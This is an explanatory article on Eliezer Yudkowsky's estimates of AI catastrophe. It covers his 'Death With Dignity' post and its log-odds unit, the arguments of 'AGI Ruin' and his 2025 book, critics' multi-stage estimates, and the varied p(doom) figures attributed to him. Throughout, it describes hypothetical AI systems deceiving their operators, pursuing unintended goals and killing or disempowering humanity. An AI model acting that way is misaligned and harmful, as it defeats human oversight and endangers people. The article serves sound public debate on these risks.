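# Eliezer Yudkowsky on the probability of AI catastrophe: near-certainty without an exact number

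## The April 2022 post and its measure of survival chances

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He focuses on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI spent most of its history on alignment research, but in a 2024 strategy update it said it expected to prioritize policy and communications from then on. Since 2022, Yudkowsky has said that if anyone builds superintelligence under present conditions, it will almost certainly kill everyone. Superintelligence here means an AI that outperforms all of humanity at essentially every mental task. Much of his writing appears on LessWrong, a forum he founded for essays on reasoning and AI.

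People who discuss this risk often quote their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* traces the term to an in-joke at the end of the 2000s among rationalists, the community around LessWrong. People use the term loosely. According to *Stop talking about p(doom)*, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us, while others also count nuclear war and climate change.

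Speakers also tend to leave out the conditions on their estimates. A conditional probability is the probability of an outcome given a stated assumption, such as "if someone builds superintelligence with present techniques". An all-things-considered probability covers every scenario, including those in which nobody builds superintelligence. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely if superintelligence is built, and that there is a 50% chance it never will be, has an all-things-considered probability of about 45%.

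Yudkowsky made his best-known statement about humanity's chances of survival on 1 April 2022, in the LessWrong post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He proposed a unit for counting progress but gave no p(doom), and some readers soon tried to convert the unit into a percentage.

### The proposal

Yudkowsky opens by saying that humanity is not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that survival is therefore "unattainable". He expects the research then under way to produce, at best, a speculative warning that some system may be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would carry on because the evidence would be uncertain and competitors would be close behind. The rest of the post is mostly about how to keep working in that situation. When prospects are this poor, he writes, "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%", and few people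 can stay motivated by that. He suggests aiming instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. In his view, humanity would die with more dignity if it heard a serious warning and ignored it than if it had never looked for the danger.

Yudkowsky used an earlier version of the phrase in early September 2021, in a text chat about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across the board. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November. An anonymous guest asked how he would reassign researchers if he were dictator. He answered that he didn't know and that hard work alone wouldn't be enough. He said people could still prepare for a miracle they couldn't foresee, and he called this preparation "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". The mainline is the course of events he most expects. A miracle is a helpful surprise that violates his model,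 and its probability need not be negligible.

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky also pictures the surviving worlds as ones where he was wrong about something important and people had kept enough competence and sanity to take advantage of it. What he calls dignity is largely preparation for that possibility. He answers "Don't be ridiculous" when an imagined questioner asks whether dignity means accepting death.

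He worries much more about people who respond to bad odds by assuming that their favourite scheme will work, because otherwise everyone is dead anyway. He argues that they rarely stop at one assumption. When they meet the next unpleasant fact, they assume that away too, and soon they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't the real one. (Three independent assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true, have a one in a thousand chance of all being true.) If the argument were valid, he says, a person could use it only once. He also objects to lying about how much hope there is, and to breaking ethical rules for a plan that will fail anyway.

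### Log odds and the logistic success curve

The unit of dignity has a technical definition. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so that 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With p for the probability of survival, and a logarithm in base 2, the formula is

$$\text{log odds} = \log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the unit is the bit. One more bit means that the odds have doubled. At small probabilities, doubling the odds and doubling the probability come to nearly the same thing, which is why Yudkowsky can say that going from "0%" to "0%" earns one bit.

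| Survival chance | Log odds before | Log odds after | Gain in bits | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.02% | −13.29 | −12.29 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | −9.96 | −8.96 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16.7 |

A reader told only that a project gained one bit cannot tell which row it belongs to. So Yudkowsky could write at length about improving humanity's chances without committing to a figure.

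Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose own schemes the post dismisses, disagreed with most of its empirical claims and disliked most of its words, but he liked measuring progress in log odds because people with very different outlooks can use it together. In a comment, he imagined that he put the risk of doom at 20% and Yudkowsky put it at 99%, and that researchers then had a major success on a problem both considered important. His estimate might fall to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%. In log odds these changes are similar, at 1.2 and 1.0 bits. In percentages they can look like a serious disagreement about the value of the work, because Christiano's estimate has halved while Yudkowsky's has fallen by about a hundredth. Another commenter compared this to two plane crash survivors swimming west, who can agree on how far they have swum even if one thinks the shore is just over the horizon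 and the other thinks it is a thousand miles away.

Plotting probability on the vertical axis against log odds on the horizontal axis gives the logistic curve, an S that is nearly flat at the bottom, steep around 50% and flat again at the top. The "logistic success curve" is the idea that effort moves a project along the horizontal axis, so the number of percentage points a given step adds depends on where the project stands.

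MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) explains this in a dialogue about a startup that wants to build drones that buy and sell goods. Amber, who has money in the company, hopes some security advice might raise its chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. Coral, a security expert, tells her that distances on the curve are multiplicative. The odds against this project start at about 1,000,000 to 1. Tactfully coaching its boss might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. If a project had a 15% chance, Coral would happily look for ways to reach 30% or 80%. The same fivefold improvement in odds would raise that project's chance to 47%.

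One commenter on the 2022 post offered a small model to explain why effort might behave this way. The model assumes that alignment research succeeds if its quality exceeds a threshold T, and that the quality researchers deliver follows a logistic distribution with mean m and spread s. The log odds of success are then proportional to (m − T)/s, so each unit added to m adds the same number of bits, wherever T lies. This result depends on the choice of distribution. With a normal distribution, the same improvement adds more bits the further m falls below T, and the optimist and the pessimist would no longer agree on what a piece of work was worth. Nobody knows which distribution fits alignment research.

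### How literally to take it

The post was dated April Fool's Day, which gave readers reason to doubt that it was serious, and Yudkowsky played on that doubt. The last imagined questioner asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke, and the reply is "Why, of course!", followed by hints that it isn't. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, then clarified in a comment that only the title and that final answer were jokes. He said the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, with no more hyperbole than Yudkowsky's posts usually contain. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, both endorsed the comment.

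Bensinger also said that "0%" was colloquial. It cannot be literal, because a chance of exactly zero has log odds of minus infinity and no project could double it.

People who know Yudkowsky's work well have guessed at how low he thinks the chance is, and their guesses span several orders of magnitude. Bensinger took it to be so low that it is hard to be calibrated about, meaning hard to give probabilities that match how often the predicted things happen. He added that a lot of progress could be made from there without reaching double digits. Another reader took it as zero to about three significant digits. When someone suggested one in a billion, the reply was that this would be a crazy number to hold and that it would be shocking if Yudkowsky held it. The response to one in 100,000 was milder.

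Despite its title, the post did not represent the views of everyone at MIRI either. Bensinger denied that the whole research team put the chance of success below 5%, and pointed to a survey he had run in May 2021. Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) reports replies from 44 of roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk, including 5 of the 17 he had asked at MIRI. One question was how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems fail to do what the people deploying them wanted. The five MIRI answers were 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, and the median for all respondents was 30%.

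Only two of the five respondents gave success a chance below 5%. The question also covered more than extinction, since a future in which people survive but lose most of what they might have had would count. Bensinger warned that such a small group might be more pessimistic or more optimistic than MIRI as a whole. He also removed the names before publishing, so none of the five answers can be attributed to Yudkowsky.

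### Is it a sensible thing to maximize?

One commenter thought the new goal was incoherent because it breaks the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty. For example, an even lottery between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives an overall chance of 0.55%, which is better than a sure 0.5%. But averaging the log odds of the two outcomes, −9.96 and −6.63 bits, gives −8.30, which is worse than the −7.64 for a sure 0.5%. If the overall chance is calculated first and then converted to log odds, the lottery scores −7.50 and is again the better option.

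So the ranking depends on when you convert probabilities to log odds, which is undesirable in a goal. The goal also gives a person reason to avoid information, because learning more about humanity's prospects tends to spread out the possible estimates, and below 50% that spread lowers the average log odds.

Bensinger told a reader puzzled by the "0%" that maximizing dignity is just a reframing of maximizing the probability that humanity survives and flourishes. If that is right, much of the objection goes away. Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so any two options with known overall chances rank the same on both scales. Yudkowsky also called log odds the "measuring units" of dignity, which doesn't amount to telling anyone to maximize average log odds, just as people can measure wealth in dollars without caring equally about every dollar.

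But the trouble returns when people add up bits across worlds they are unsure about, which a habit of counting dignity points encourages. Suppose you think there is a 90% probability that the survival chance is 0.1% and a 10% probability that it is 50%. One project would add two bits if the chance is 0.1% and none if it is 50%. A second would add one bit if the chance is 50% and none if it is 0.1%. The first project is worth 1.8 expected bits and the second 0.1, yet the first raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.3 percentage points and the second by about 1.7. Bensinger's reading gives the right answer here, but only because under it you ignore the bits and go back to probabilities.

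Another commenter in the thread defended log odds as a short-run rule. A gambler who expects many more bets stakes a fraction of the bankroll each time, and turns down a 51% chance of doubling it against a 49% chance of ruin. Someone at the bottom of the success curve is in a similar position if future opportunities will multiply the odds and none will add ten percentage points at once. The commenter conceded the formal point that the long-run aim is still plain probability, but the argument seems about right as a defence of the heuristic. Someone objected in a further reply that anyone who really expects the odds to keep improving should already hold a higher estimate.

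### Dignity or outs

The unit was meant to help people keep going, but this purpose also met resistance. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes adopting the unit as a change of goals. Humanity either survives or doesn't, so if survival looks out of reach, nothing you do seems to matter, whereas the log odds of survival can always go up a little. The piece adds that changing your goals is risky.

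Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but objects to its name. Ladish describes the same strategy with a term from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a player who is far behind works out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and plays as if one of them will come. "Dying with dignity" made him think of terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and he found it depressing. He also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. He allowed that parts of Yudkowsky's post might be a joke, but was pretty sure that Yudkowsky meant most of it, because he had heard him make much the same claims on other days of the year.

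Several commenters thought the card game analogy was misleading because a Magic player can list the outs, while nobody can list all the ways humanity might survive. People who believe they have found the only way may ruin others they never noticed, or talk themselves into something reckless, which is close to the error Yudkowsky spends much of his post attacking. Another commenter defended "dignity" as a better measure because one plan can be plainly more dignified than another even when both appear to have a 0% chance of survival, which gives people a way to choose between them. Ladish was confident only that his version worked for him and for people like him.

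### The charge that the post started p(doom)

*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* (2025), a LessWrong post of 22 August, reproduces an exchange on X that began when Yudkowsky complained about people trading p(doom) figures. A LessWrong user called Orthonormal told him that the habit was a predictable result of the discussion his April 2022 post had started, because he had described success in terms of remote log odds. Yudkowsky answered that he had been writing about how to shift the log odds, and that the post "at no point tried to give an absolute number".

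This describes the text accurately, with one qualification. If doubling a chance leaves it at 0% to the nearest whole percent, the chance was below 0.25% to begin with. The phrase is too colloquial to support so precise a figure, but readers had reason to think they had learned roughly where he stood.

Orthonormal's claim about origins is harder to defend. The term was more than a decade old by 2022, and Bensinger had been collecting probabilities of this kind a year before the post. A commenter under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* also remembered people in the San Francisco Bay Area asking for p(doom) before the post appeared, which the commenter found annoying and pointless. The person who reposted the exchange had long assumed that Yudkowsky more or less coined the term. He partly agreed with Orthonormal, but attributed the habit mostly to a culture that likes to attach probabilities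 to things.

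## His argument for near-certain catastrophe

In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky took humanity's poor prospects as given and offered few reasons for them. He set out the reasons two months later, in June 2022, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long numbered list of difficulties that he thinks would make the usual plans for surviving AGI fail. He then presented the argument to a wider public in a February 2023 interview on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency, in an essay for TIME that March, and in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares.

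Yudkowsky is nearly certain of catastrophe because he thinks survival takes particular technical knowledge that nobody has, and that people won't get a good outcome by luck. He didn't reach this view by calculating a probability. On Bankless he compared AI developers to a team writing a new operating system who have heard of computer security but doubt that it is hard. He put that team's chance of producing a secure system at "effectively zero".

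### From training to extinction

Developers train a modern AI system by choosing a score, such as how well the system predicts text, and running gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the system's internal numbers a little at a time in whatever direction improves the score. They don't write goals into the system. Yudkowsky argues that a good score in training is weak evidence of what the system will pursue in other circumstances.

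His main evidence is natural selection, the only known case of a simple optimisation process producing general intelligence. For millions of generations it favoured whatever left more copies of an organism's genes, yet humans had no concept of a gene until scientists worked it out. Instead, they had appetites that led to reproduction in their ancestors' environment. Today the same appetites lead them to use contraception and eat ice cream, which combines more sugar, salt and fat than anything their ancestors could find. Yudkowsky expects gradient descent to leave a similar jumble of drives in an AI, probably a stranger one.

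The comparison shows that this can happen, but not how often, since there is only one case. The forum essay "Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", a philosophy blogger's review of the book, points to several differences between AI training and natural selection. Engineers can plan ahead, train a system in many environments and correct what they dislike, whereas natural selection had no foresight and rewarded organisms for reproducing whether or not they cared about it.

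"AGI Ruin" contains an answer that doesn't depend on evolution. Developers have to train a system in settings where failure is harmless and then rely on it in settings where failure would be fatal. A system too weak to overpower its operators never faces a real choice about whether to do so. More varied training may well help, but no developer can safely include the situation that matters most.

Yudkowsky thinks that most of the unintended goals a superintelligence could end up with leave no room for people, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, and humans and their farms are made of both. In the follow-up Q&A to the Bankless interview, a listener asked why an AI wouldn't leave Earth and ignore us. According to the transcript, Yudkowsky agreed that it would only have to care about humans a tiny bit to spare them. But he thought getting it to care a tiny bit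 was as hard as getting it to care completely, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 only occasionally still needs all of Windows 11.

That analogy assumes that concern for humans is a single complicated thing that developers either build or fail to build. Human concern for animals arose partly as a by-product of something else, and something similar might happen in a system trained on human writing. Yudkowsky replies that our sympathy for cows and chickens came out of the details of our evolutionary history and won't appear from nowhere. The reviewer also doubts the argument because it depends on goals without limits, while most people have aims that don't require conquering the Earth.

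The argument also depends on there being no second try. Scientific fields usually start out optimistic and learn from their failures, and Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers could solve alignment the same way if they had fifty years and unlimited attempts. In "AGI Ruin" he says that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But the first time a system that can kill everyone seriously fails, nobody will be left to learn from it. One careful company stopping at a weak system wouldn't help either, because he expects five more groups to reach the dangerous level within two years of the first.

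"AGI Ruin" says that Yudkowsky would accept a powerful, useful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't asking for a guarantee of safety. He adds that anyone who could reduce the risk from near-certainty to that level could probably get it below 5% with only slightly more effort. He therefore expects a project to be either almost certain to fail or fairly safe, with little in between. This helps explain why he distrusts analyses that give every step a middling probability.

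Yudkowsky admits that he must be wrong about something, but he doesn't think this should make anyone much more hopeful. He argues that if you made a mistake in building the first rocket ever, it would be surprising if the mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. This reasoning is fair for rockets, because nearly all possible rockets fail. His critics dispute whether nearly all possible superintelligences would kill everyone, and someone who thinks that question is open will move their estimate away from near-certainty to reflect their uncertainty.

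### Predicting the winner without the moves

On Bankless, co-host David Hoffman suggested that nobody can know what happens once a superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky disagreed, using the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Although you can't predict Stockfish's next move unless you play at least as well as it does, you can predict that it will win, because you know which final positions it is steering towards and that it steers better than you. To Yudkowsky, describing a future in which a superintelligence with other goals has left everybody alive is like claiming that Stockfish played badly and lost.

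The Stockfish analogy supports only part of the case. We know Stockfish is trying to win at chess because its programmers gave it that goal, but Yudkowsky argues that nobody will know what an AI is trying to do. His prediction therefore relies on the earlier claim that almost any goal would leave humans out. The reviewer also doubts that skill carries over so easily from chess to the world. The reviewer argues that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world from inside a computer, and that inventing a weapon might take experiments an AI couldn't run in secret. Yudkowsky answers that humans aren't the upper limit of intelligence, and that technology looks impossible until someone invents it.

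Yudkowsky is much less confident about timing. When Hoffman asked how close humanity was to an AI that could build smarter AIs, he replied, "How the heck would I know?" He also said that he hadn't seen ChatGPT coming. This uncertainty is consistent with his confidence about the outcome, just as a novice can be sure of losing to Stockfish without knowing whether it will take twenty moves or sixty.

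### If anyone builds it

Yudkowsky nearly always attaches a condition to his claim. In the TIME essay, he writes that the most likely result of building superhuman AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances" is that everyone dies. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* quotes a similar condition from the book, "using anything remotely like current techniques".

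His overall view also depends on whether anyone builds such a system. The essay called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced by airstrikes on illegal data centres if necessary. In a note added two days after publication, Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't expect governments to adopt this, and that "I expect that we all die." He also wrote that this might not happen if a coalition of countries decided to act.

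The table uses invented numbers to show how far apart the two claims can be. It assumes there is no catastrophe unless someone builds superintelligence with present methods, so the last column is the product of the other two.

| Person | Chance that someone builds it with present methods | Chance of catastrophe if they do | Chance of catastrophe, all things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 98% | 96% |
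| B | 50% | 98% | 49% |
| C | 10% | 98% | 9.8% |
| D | 98% | 50% | 49% |

A, B and C agree completely about the technology, and all three could endorse the book's title. B and D would give the same p(doom), but B thinks death is almost certain if someone builds the system, while D thinks the chance is 50%.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, insists on this distinction in his reply to the review. He says the authors consider the title claim an easy call, but not whether humanity will build AI soon. He calls the position "conditional doom, but also conditional hope", and writes that MIRI's greatest hope is a global ban that gives alignment research time to catch up.

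### Five safeguards and a 2.6% chance

The reviewer thinks near-certainty is unreasonable because a catastrophe requires several separate safeguards to fail. He assigns each a probability of working, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

| Safeguard | Chance it works | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training turns out to be enough to align them | 70% | 30% |
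| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 30% |
| AI causes a frightening near miss and people shut it down | 60% | 40% |
| AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the chances of failure gives

$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6%. The reviewer finds even this risk appalling, at about one in forty. He also points out that a person who gave each failure a 90% chance would end up at only 59%. To reach 95% by this route, you would have to put each of the five failures at about 99%.

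Two of the safeguards are ways for humanity to stop, so they aren't really objections to the book's title. If superintelligence were certain to arrive and nobody stepped in after a near miss, his other three figures would give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. That is still far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty, so most of the disagreement is about alignment.

Yudkowsky had objected to this style of reasoning in a 2016 Facebook post about what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, a 50% chance at each of the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

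Yudkowsky identified three errors. People don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have gone through, even though a candidate who has already won four times is probably stronger than they thought. They also overlook other routes to the same result. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the idea, gives the example of Trump, who won enough delegates to skip the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth stage. Finally, people prefer to give each stage a moderate probability, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages.

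The multiplication is valid if the numbers are right. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional and that he had left out alternative routes on purpose, because he thought one path was far more likely than any other. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

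The reviewer knows about the fallacy and says he conditioned each step on the failure of the others. Harms doubts that he updated enough. The second and third safeguards show why this matters. Suppose there is a 25% chance that alignment is hard, in which case each approach fails 90% of the time, and a 75% chance that it is easy, in which case each fails 10% of the time. Before anyone tries, each approach has a 30% chance of failing. Once ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that better methods also fail rises to 70%. Replacing the second 30% with 70% raises the final figure from 2.6% to 6.0%.

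Harms also objects that the 2.6% estimate leaves out some routes to catastrophe, such as people deliberately using AI to cause one, which Harms puts at about 8%. In *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk*, Eli Lifland raises a related concern about an earlier estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Lifland thinks that listing the steps towards catastrophe biases people towards low estimates, and that it is better to ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

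These corrections could multiply the reviewer's figure several times over, but the result would still be far from near-certainty. To get there, Yudkowsky has to assume that the safeguards fail together, nearly all of them because nobody knows how to control what a powerful AI will pursue. The reviewer has to assume that the safeguards are different enough that the failure of one is little evidence that the next will fail.

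Yudkowsky's own reasoning is open to a version of the same charge, since he thinks many things must go right on the first try. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* is a dialogue in which the pessimist, Doomimir, supposes that 24 things change when an AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that researchers prepare solutions for 18 of them. He is sure that some of those solutions will fail. Simplicia wonders whether this is the fallacy he usually derides. If each of the 18 solutions independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is only 15%. At 99% each, it is 83%. Listing enough requirements for something can make it look unlikely, and *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing enough ways for it to happen can have the opposite effect.

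The choice of stages can favour either side, as Harms unintentionally illustrates. To mock the practice of giving each stage a modest-sounding figure, he imagines someone who assigns a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years and so calculates a 63% chance of extinction.

### How much weight his confidence deserves

Harms concedes that the book alone shouldn't make a non-expert as pessimistic as its authors. He says their confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. Outsiders can't inspect that experience, so they have to decide how far to trust it.

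Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in 2022 that people were giving Yudkowsky's views on AI risk too much weight. He wrote in response to "Death with Dignity", which he thought had a large effect on readers while offering little new argument. He accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk longer than anyone and had developed many of the original arguments. But he also pointed to Yudkowsky's history of dramatic predictions. By Garfinkel's account, Yudkowsky decided in his late teens and early twenties that nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within a decade, and spent years trying to prevent it. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

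Garfinkel later accepted some criticism of the post. He agreed that he hadn't adequately explained how to weigh the two sides of Yudkowsky's record, and that his examples were a poor basis for a general verdict because he had picked the ones that came to mind. The post itself had called them cherry-picked. In hindsight, he might also have left one out. But he still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that the nanotechnology episode was too similar to the present claim to dismiss as youthful error.

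One alignment researcher replied that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that those who make no bold claims only look more reliable. The researcher argued that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had done better at this than almost anyone. Garfinkel answered that the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the danger was 5% or 99%. He seems right, because having the idea early is good evidence that someone can spot important problems but much weaker evidence that their percentages are accurate.

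Yudkowsky distrusts judging a claim by the people who make it. In the Bankless Q&A, he considered someone who knows only that people once said nuclear weapons would destroy the world and now say the same of AI. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event as (times it has happened + 1) / (occasions observed + 2). With one past case and no catastrophe, it gives a one in three chance of catastrophe from AI. He said you have to learn how nuclear weapons and AI work to make a better estimate. He called his own view "a falsifiable hypothesis", though if it is not falsified, everyone will be dead.

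Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) take the opposite view in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They wrote the essay for the website of their AI company, Mechanize, in response to critics who say its work will destroy the world. They chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares because the AI safety community has no standard argument but does, in their view, have a central figure.

Some of what Yudkowsky's side says does invite the charge. "AGI Ruin" predicts that many alignment problems won't appear until systems are dangerous, so good behaviour by weaker systems is poor evidence of safety. Harms says that current models already visibly misbehave, but that he wouldn't consider them aligned even if everything seemed fine. But by the rules of probability, if seeing a model misbehave would make you more worried, then looking for misbehaviour and not finding it must make you at least a little less worried.

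An untestable claim can still be true, and the claim that superintelligence built this way will be safe is no easier to test in advance. Parts of Yudkowsky's case could be shown wrong before anyone builds a superintelligence. He says that nobody has a general way to put a chosen goal inside an AI or to verify that it is there. A method that kept working as systems grew more capable would be strong evidence against his case. On Bankless, he predicted that superintelligence will kill everyone before weaker AIs have killed a million people. If weaker AIs killed that many and humanity survived, he would be wrong about the order of events, though he doubted that people would learn much from such a disaster.

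## The percentages attributed to him

Published figures for Yudkowsky's p(doom) range from over 90% to 99.999%. All of them were reported by other people, who remembered him saying a number or worked one out from his writing, and compilers then copied the figures into lists. A brief search of his posts and interviews found no percentage in his own words, though there may well be one in an interview.

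Those lists now matter to more people. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an online panic broke out in September 2026 when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction, often 10% or 20% and sometimes far more. It is hard to find evidence that Yudkowsky sat down and estimated the chance that AI kills everyone, though a newcomer who finds him near the top of such a list will probably assume that he did.

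### Numbers people say he gave

The online tables that put Yudkowsky above 95% take the figure from Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023), which reported that he says his number is higher than that. (One table dates the article 12 July 2023, probably by swapping the day and month of the actual date, 7 December.) The figure is the closest thing to a self-reported p(doom), but it is only a lower bound, consistent with both 96% and 99.9%. The tables that copy it don't give a time period or any conditions.

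The best-known precise figure is 99.5%. The technology journalist Kevin Roose opened his 2025 New York Times profile, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, by recalling that when they first met, Yudkowsky gave this as the chance that AI was going to kill Roose. Roose doesn't say when they met or whether Yudkowsky attached a condition, even in the longer version that the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*.

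The 99.5% figure is also hard to interpret because it refers to Roose's death rather than human extinction. AI could kill him and leave other people alive, or it could kill everyone after he had died of something else. Taken literally, the figure leaves a combined 0.5% chance that an illness or accident will kill Roose first, or that superintelligence will arrive late or never. Someone could believe that only if they were almost sure superintelligence was coming soon, but Yudkowsky told the Bankless hosts that he didn't know how close it was. He was probably speaking loosely, or leaving out the condition "if anyone builds it".

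The Guardian put Yudkowsky's estimate "north of 99%" in 2025. In 2024 it reported him as giving humanity "a shred of a chance", but a shred could mean 3% or 0.01%, so the phrase doesn't show which of the percentages attributed to him is right.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave the highest figure when he put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999% in a video. According to an unsigned note on *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that figure is wrong, and five nines would be "an insane degree of confidence". The note doesn't include a replacement figure, but Yudkowsky co-wrote the book, so it is reasonable to treat 99.999% as a ceiling, which still leaves 99.9% possible.

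### Numbers people inferred

In March 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander listed estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from people who worry about AI. Most entries were plain numbers, such as 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, but Alexander wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to think" more than 90%. He warned that the list made Yudkowsky look more isolated than he was. Everyone else on it was at 50% or below, but only because Alexander had trouble thinking of other famous pessimists who had publicly given a number. Alexander's own estimate was about 33%.

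Later that year, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus hedged in the same way in his essay *p(doom)*, writing that Yudkowsky "seems to put it at near 100%". Marcus did specify that he meant the probability of human extinction soon, "say in the next hundred years". He had recently attended a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area where people introduced themselves by giving their name and their p(doom).

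A published abstract of Garfinkel's *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) attributes to Yudkowsky the view that misaligned AI has "a virtually 100% chance" of killing everyone. This claim is much narrower than a p(doom) because it applies only if AI is misaligned. Someone who thought there was only a 5% chance of that could still agree with it.

The most formal of these readings is in *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a wiki page by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. The page lists Yudkowsky's probability of AGI "killing literally everyone" as "~1" and cites "AGI Ruin". The phrase comes from a passage about what Yudkowsky would settle for, in which he writes that practically all of the difficulty is in getting to "less than certainty of killing ...".

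"~1" is a fair reading of the sentence as a statement about what happens when people build AGI without first making great progress on alignment. If getting below certainty is the hard part, then he thinks catastrophe is close to certain by default. But the wiki also has a column that marks this as his latest estimate and a best guess rather than a conditional estimate. The sentence doesn't support that, because it doesn't address how likely people are to build AGI without that progress, and the same passage also contains a figure of under 5% for a project that gets past near-certainty.

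The wiki is better at recording the conditions attached to other people's estimates. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, has three rows for the chance that AI causes significant harm: 60–70% with no safety work, 30–40% with a middling amount and 10–20% in the best case. If the compilers had treated "AGI Ruin" the same way, Yudkowsky would have at least two rows. They warn that the page is an early draft that may contain errors, and that its numbers give a partial view of people's thinking at one moment.

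The table sets out the figures whose basis is clear.

| Figure | Publisher and date | What it rests on | Event and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually 100% | Garfinkel, 2022 | Abstract's paraphrase of his public views | Everyone dies, if AI is misaligned |
| About 1 | AI Impacts, under 2022 | Compilers' reading of "AGI Ruin" | AGI kills literally everyone; entry gives no condition |
| Over 90% | Scott Alexander, March 2023 | Inference ("seems to think") | Risk from AI; no period or condition |
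| Near 100% | Marcus, 2023 | Inference ("seems to put it") | Human extinction within about a century |
| Over 95% | Fast Company, December 2023 | Reported speech | AI doomsday; copied without period or condition |
| 99.5% | The New York Times, September 2025 | Roose's memory of their first meeting | AI kills Roose; no period or condition |
| 99.999% | Hinton, in a video | Hinton's statement, which the book's website rejects | "The dangers" of AI |

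### How the lists mix different claims

PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, compiled by a group that campaigns to halt AI development, puts Yudkowsky second. Only Roman Yampolskiy, another AI safety researcher, is higher. Just below Yudkowsky, for comparison, is Russian roulette with ten pulls of the trigger. If the player spins the cylinder before each pull, the chance of dying is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{10} \approx 84\%$$

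which gives a reader some feel for the top of the list. PauseAI warns that people use different definitions and often leave out the period. Its founder, Joep Meindertsma, appears further down with a note explaining that the 60% he leaves for survival consists largely of "we can pause". His number therefore includes his hopes for politics. If Yudkowsky meant his as a claim about what happens once somebody builds superintelligence, the two don't belong on one scale.

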